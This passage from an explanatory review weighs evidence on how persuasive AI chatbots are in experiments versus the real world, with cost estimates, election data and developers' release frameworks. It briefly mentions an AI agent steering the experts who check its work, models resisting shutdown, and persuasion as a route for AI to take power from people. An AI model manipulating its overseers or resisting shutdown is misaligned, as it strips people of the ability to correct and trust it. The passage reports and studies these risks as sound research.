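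The third assumption, that people who answer an advert will respond like people in a paid study, is the most doubtful. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid panel members seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage. The steps also affect each other. If most of the people who accept already agree with the campaign, it has little to gain from them, however persuasive the chatbot is.

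### The case that experiments overstate the danger

Doubling any one of these factors doubles the result, but some are much easier to double than others. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the example, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the gain from 140 people to 280, while increasing the share of people who accept from 1% to 20% would raise it to 2,800. Current models differ by much less than that 20-fold increase. In the November 2025 comparison, the best of four frontier models was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the worst.

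Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) points out that we don't know when people would talk to a persuading bot without being paid. Telling them the bot's purpose may make them less willing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the persuasive aim cut the effect by 6.8 points, and participants argued back more and found the chatbot colder. These participants had to finish the conversation, but a voter outside the experiment could close the window.

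#### The cost of a persuaded voter

In two survey experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey, including the cost of getting people's attention. These estimates used the effect of about 5 percentage points that remained after a month in the first experiment.

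| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper, and Simon cites nearly the same figures as a sign that persuasion is now cheap, but the comparison depends on how much of each survey effect survives in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much survives for video adverts. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. (This is a different measure from the 14% that lasts in the worked example.) Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, for the adverts and assumed that the chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

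With the median answer, the advert's effect is 0.7 points and a persuaded voter costs about $7. The advert is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. These estimates use a price of $50 per thousand views, which came from practitioners who had bought adverts in the 2024 election. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10, and at those prices a persuaded voter would cost $5 to $16 even under the 1% assumption.

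Chen and colleagues describe the estimate as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbots. It indicates how cheap chatbots might be under those assumptions, but it is weak evidence that they already cost less than adverts. Newer models are more persuasive than the two they tested, but in the later comparison chatbots were only about 50% more persuasive than a campaign video, which wouldn't close a gap this large.

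Scale also limits how many votes a campaign could gain. The panel had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults might gain 57,000. Chen and colleagues consider that estimate optimistic because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

#### Elections and influence operations

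If AI persuasion worked as well outside experiments as inside them, we might expect to see its effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would produce 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. If each long exchange had the 10-point effect in the example, the campaign would gain 170 to 340 people before any of the effect faded.

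This reply rate is the most useful part of Tadepalli's evidence, because it measures a step that the experiments skip. His evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost badly and did about four points worse than the polls predicted in key races. But nobody knows how they would have done without the adverts, and a one-point gain would be hidden by a four-point polling error in the other direction. AI-generated adverts are also very different from conversations with an AI.

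Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. The low scores suggest that AI-written posts don't attract readers by themselves. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and this report came out in 2024, before the models that beat expert persuaders.

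### The case that experiments understate the danger

A company has much less trouble reaching people who already use its assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to choose is already attentive and wants a recommendation. In the e-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could have been due to chance. When offered cash instead of their books, people who had been steered towards their choice also valued it at least as much as other shoppers valued theirs, so they don't seem to have agreed just to be polite.

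This differs greatly from the political study, where disclosure reduced the effect by several points. One plausible reason is that a voter who learns of a chatbot's aim has a position to defend, while a shopper choosing between unfamiliar books often doesn't. Requiring chatbots to disclose their aims might therefore protect people less when they shop than when they discuss politics.

An assistant with many users can also have a larger total effect than a more persuasive campaign chatbot, so a small effect per person isn't necessarily reassuring. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion shifted the estimated vote by about 1 percentage point, even though 40% of the group never saw an argument. The estimate is imprecise, but a shift of that size among a million users would be 10,000 people, ten times as many as the campaign in the example gains before its effect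 fades.

Most experiments also test a single conversation with a chatbot the participant has no relationship with. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form relationships with them, though they add that keeping people engaged for that long would be expensive. The month-long trial of warmer and colder models shows that attachment can grow, but its results on persuasion aren't out yet. The effect of a longer relationship on persuasion is therefore still unknown, and it could be large or almost zero.

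Experiments can also miss effects on vulnerable people. Researchers have good reasons to exclude people whom a study might harm, and an average can hide the few who remain. Suppose one user in 100 is so susceptible that a conversation moves her by 50 points, and nobody else moves. The average effect is then half a point. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would include about ten such users per group and would probably not detect the effect.

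Effects can also be too diffuse to observe. If an assistant with 50 million users shifted a close vote among them by 0.2 percentage points, it would change 100,000 votes. The formula given earlier implies that a trial would need about 980,000 people in each group to detect that shift reliably, before any adjustment for starting views. The company operating the assistant could run such a trial, but outside researchers would struggle to, and nobody could detect the shift from the election result alone.

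For some threats, the number of people reached hardly matters. A fraudster needs only one finance officer to approve a payment, and an attacker needs only one maintainer to accept malicious code. The multiplication above doesn't suit these cases. Researchers would instead need to know how often a model succeeds with a particular kind of person who has been trained to refuse.

The evidence on mass political persuasion by an unfamiliar chatbot favours Simon and Tadepalli, because the low response rates have been measured and the losses multiply. It is much less informative about assistants that people already consult every day. UK AISI, which has run many of the largest experiments, calls the real-world effects uncertain.

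### Forethought's estimates for the lab and the world

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, tries to judge how persuasive AI is overall. He uses four rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own task, the best humans, and performance meaningfully beyond the best humans. In October 2026, his best guess was that AI was between the median person and the median professional.

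In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) puts mid-2026 models between the professional and peak human tiers of persuasion in laboratory settings, but between the median person and the median professional in the real world. The real-world estimate covers much that short text conversations don't, such as diplomacy, long relationships and building a political movement, so a model's win over champion debaters can't confirm or refute it.

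Linch gives more weight to his overall impression of the world than to the experiments. He observes that little seems to have changed, and people in persuasion-heavy jobs use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do. If the models were already as good as professionals at much of this work, he would expect the rapid uptake seen in software engineering. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Campaigns and sales teams may avoid using the models because they fear embarrassment or because of developers' rules, in which case low uptake would be weak evidence about the models' ability. Linch thinks most researchers who run the experiments would rate current models as more persuasive than he does.

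Although his estimate for the present is low, he is very concerned about the future. He thinks models could soon be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, and that this ability matters in many of the earliest ways AI could take power from people. He has since become somewhat less confident that such models will arrive before fully automated AI research.

### How developers use persuasion tests in release decisions

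A developer deciding whether to release a model has the same problem, because a measured effect does not by itself establish harm. Google has a formal threshold for manipulation, OpenAI removed its threshold in 2025, and Anthropic has published studies that measure influence.

#### Google DeepMind

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) keeps it as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with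 a world without generative AI.

Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It runs early warning tests and compares the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If it reaches the critical level, they must write a safety case (a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe), and an internal body must approve it. Later versions need a new full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning.

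Experiments with human participants provide part of the evidence. A company representative says in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the new tests include studies with people. Google DeepMind (2026) links the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro to the manipulation level.

Those studies can't establish whether a model has reached the level, though. An odds ratio for moving hypothetical money between fictional funds is evidence that a model can change beliefs. To judge whether this could lead to severe harm, Google also has to estimate how many people a misuser could reach, in which settings, and how long the change would last. The definition gives no number for any of these, and Google labels the level exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

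Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so its threshold mainly concerns people who use a model to manipulate others. When Google weighs the remaining risk of a model that scores high, it may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weak safeguards. It could therefore find a very persuasive model acceptable to release partly because others are just as persuasive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the updated framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

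#### OpenAI

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The framework rated each risk on a scale from low to critical.

Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium persuasion risk mainly because people judged its messages to be persuasive. How persuasive a message seems is a poor guide to how much it changes minds, so the rating could have been far too high or too low.

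In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

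OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The last one seems most likely, because most changes of opinion fade and people can correct false beliefs. But fraud victims may never get their money back, and an election result may stand even after people learn that a chatbot swayed it.

The change also means that much of the evidence now comes after a release, from misuse that investigators find. Previously, a high persuasion score could delay a release, but the 2025 framework requires no persuasion score for release. Investigating misuse works well for detecting influence operations, which leave traces in accounts and posts, but less well for detecting a gradual shift across millions of ordinary conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, and that the AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna described it as a shift in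 approach.

#### Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic published a persuasion test that measured participants' support for a claim before and after they read an argument written by a person or a model. Linch summarises the result as Claude 3 being roughly as persuasive as human writers. Chen and colleagues prefer this design to OpenAI's ratings but found parts of it unclear. For example, the group that read human arguments contained many more repeat participants than the groups that read AI arguments.

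The company's 2026 study of expert analysts examined a different risk, that an agent could steer the people who are supposed to check its work. Both are research studies, so they can inform a decision about releasing a model, but they don't establish what result should delay the release.

### Checking a headline claim

A claim that a model is "more persuasive than humans" is easier to judge with answers to a few questions:

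1. Which humans did the model beat, and could they work as they normally do?
2. Which version of the model did the researchers test, and what did they tell it to do?
3. Did people change a rating, sign something or give up money of their own?
4. How large is the gap between the model and the humans, and how wide is its confidence interval?
5. How much of the effect remained weeks or months later?
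6. Were the model's claims true, and did people know what it wanted?
7. Would people have had the conversation without being paid?

The headline that AI is three times as persuasive as professional fundraisers comes from the Save the Children experiment. That experiment compared typed appeals for part of a £1 bonus and found no detectable effect on later donations. An accurate headline would be that, in paid text chats, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.
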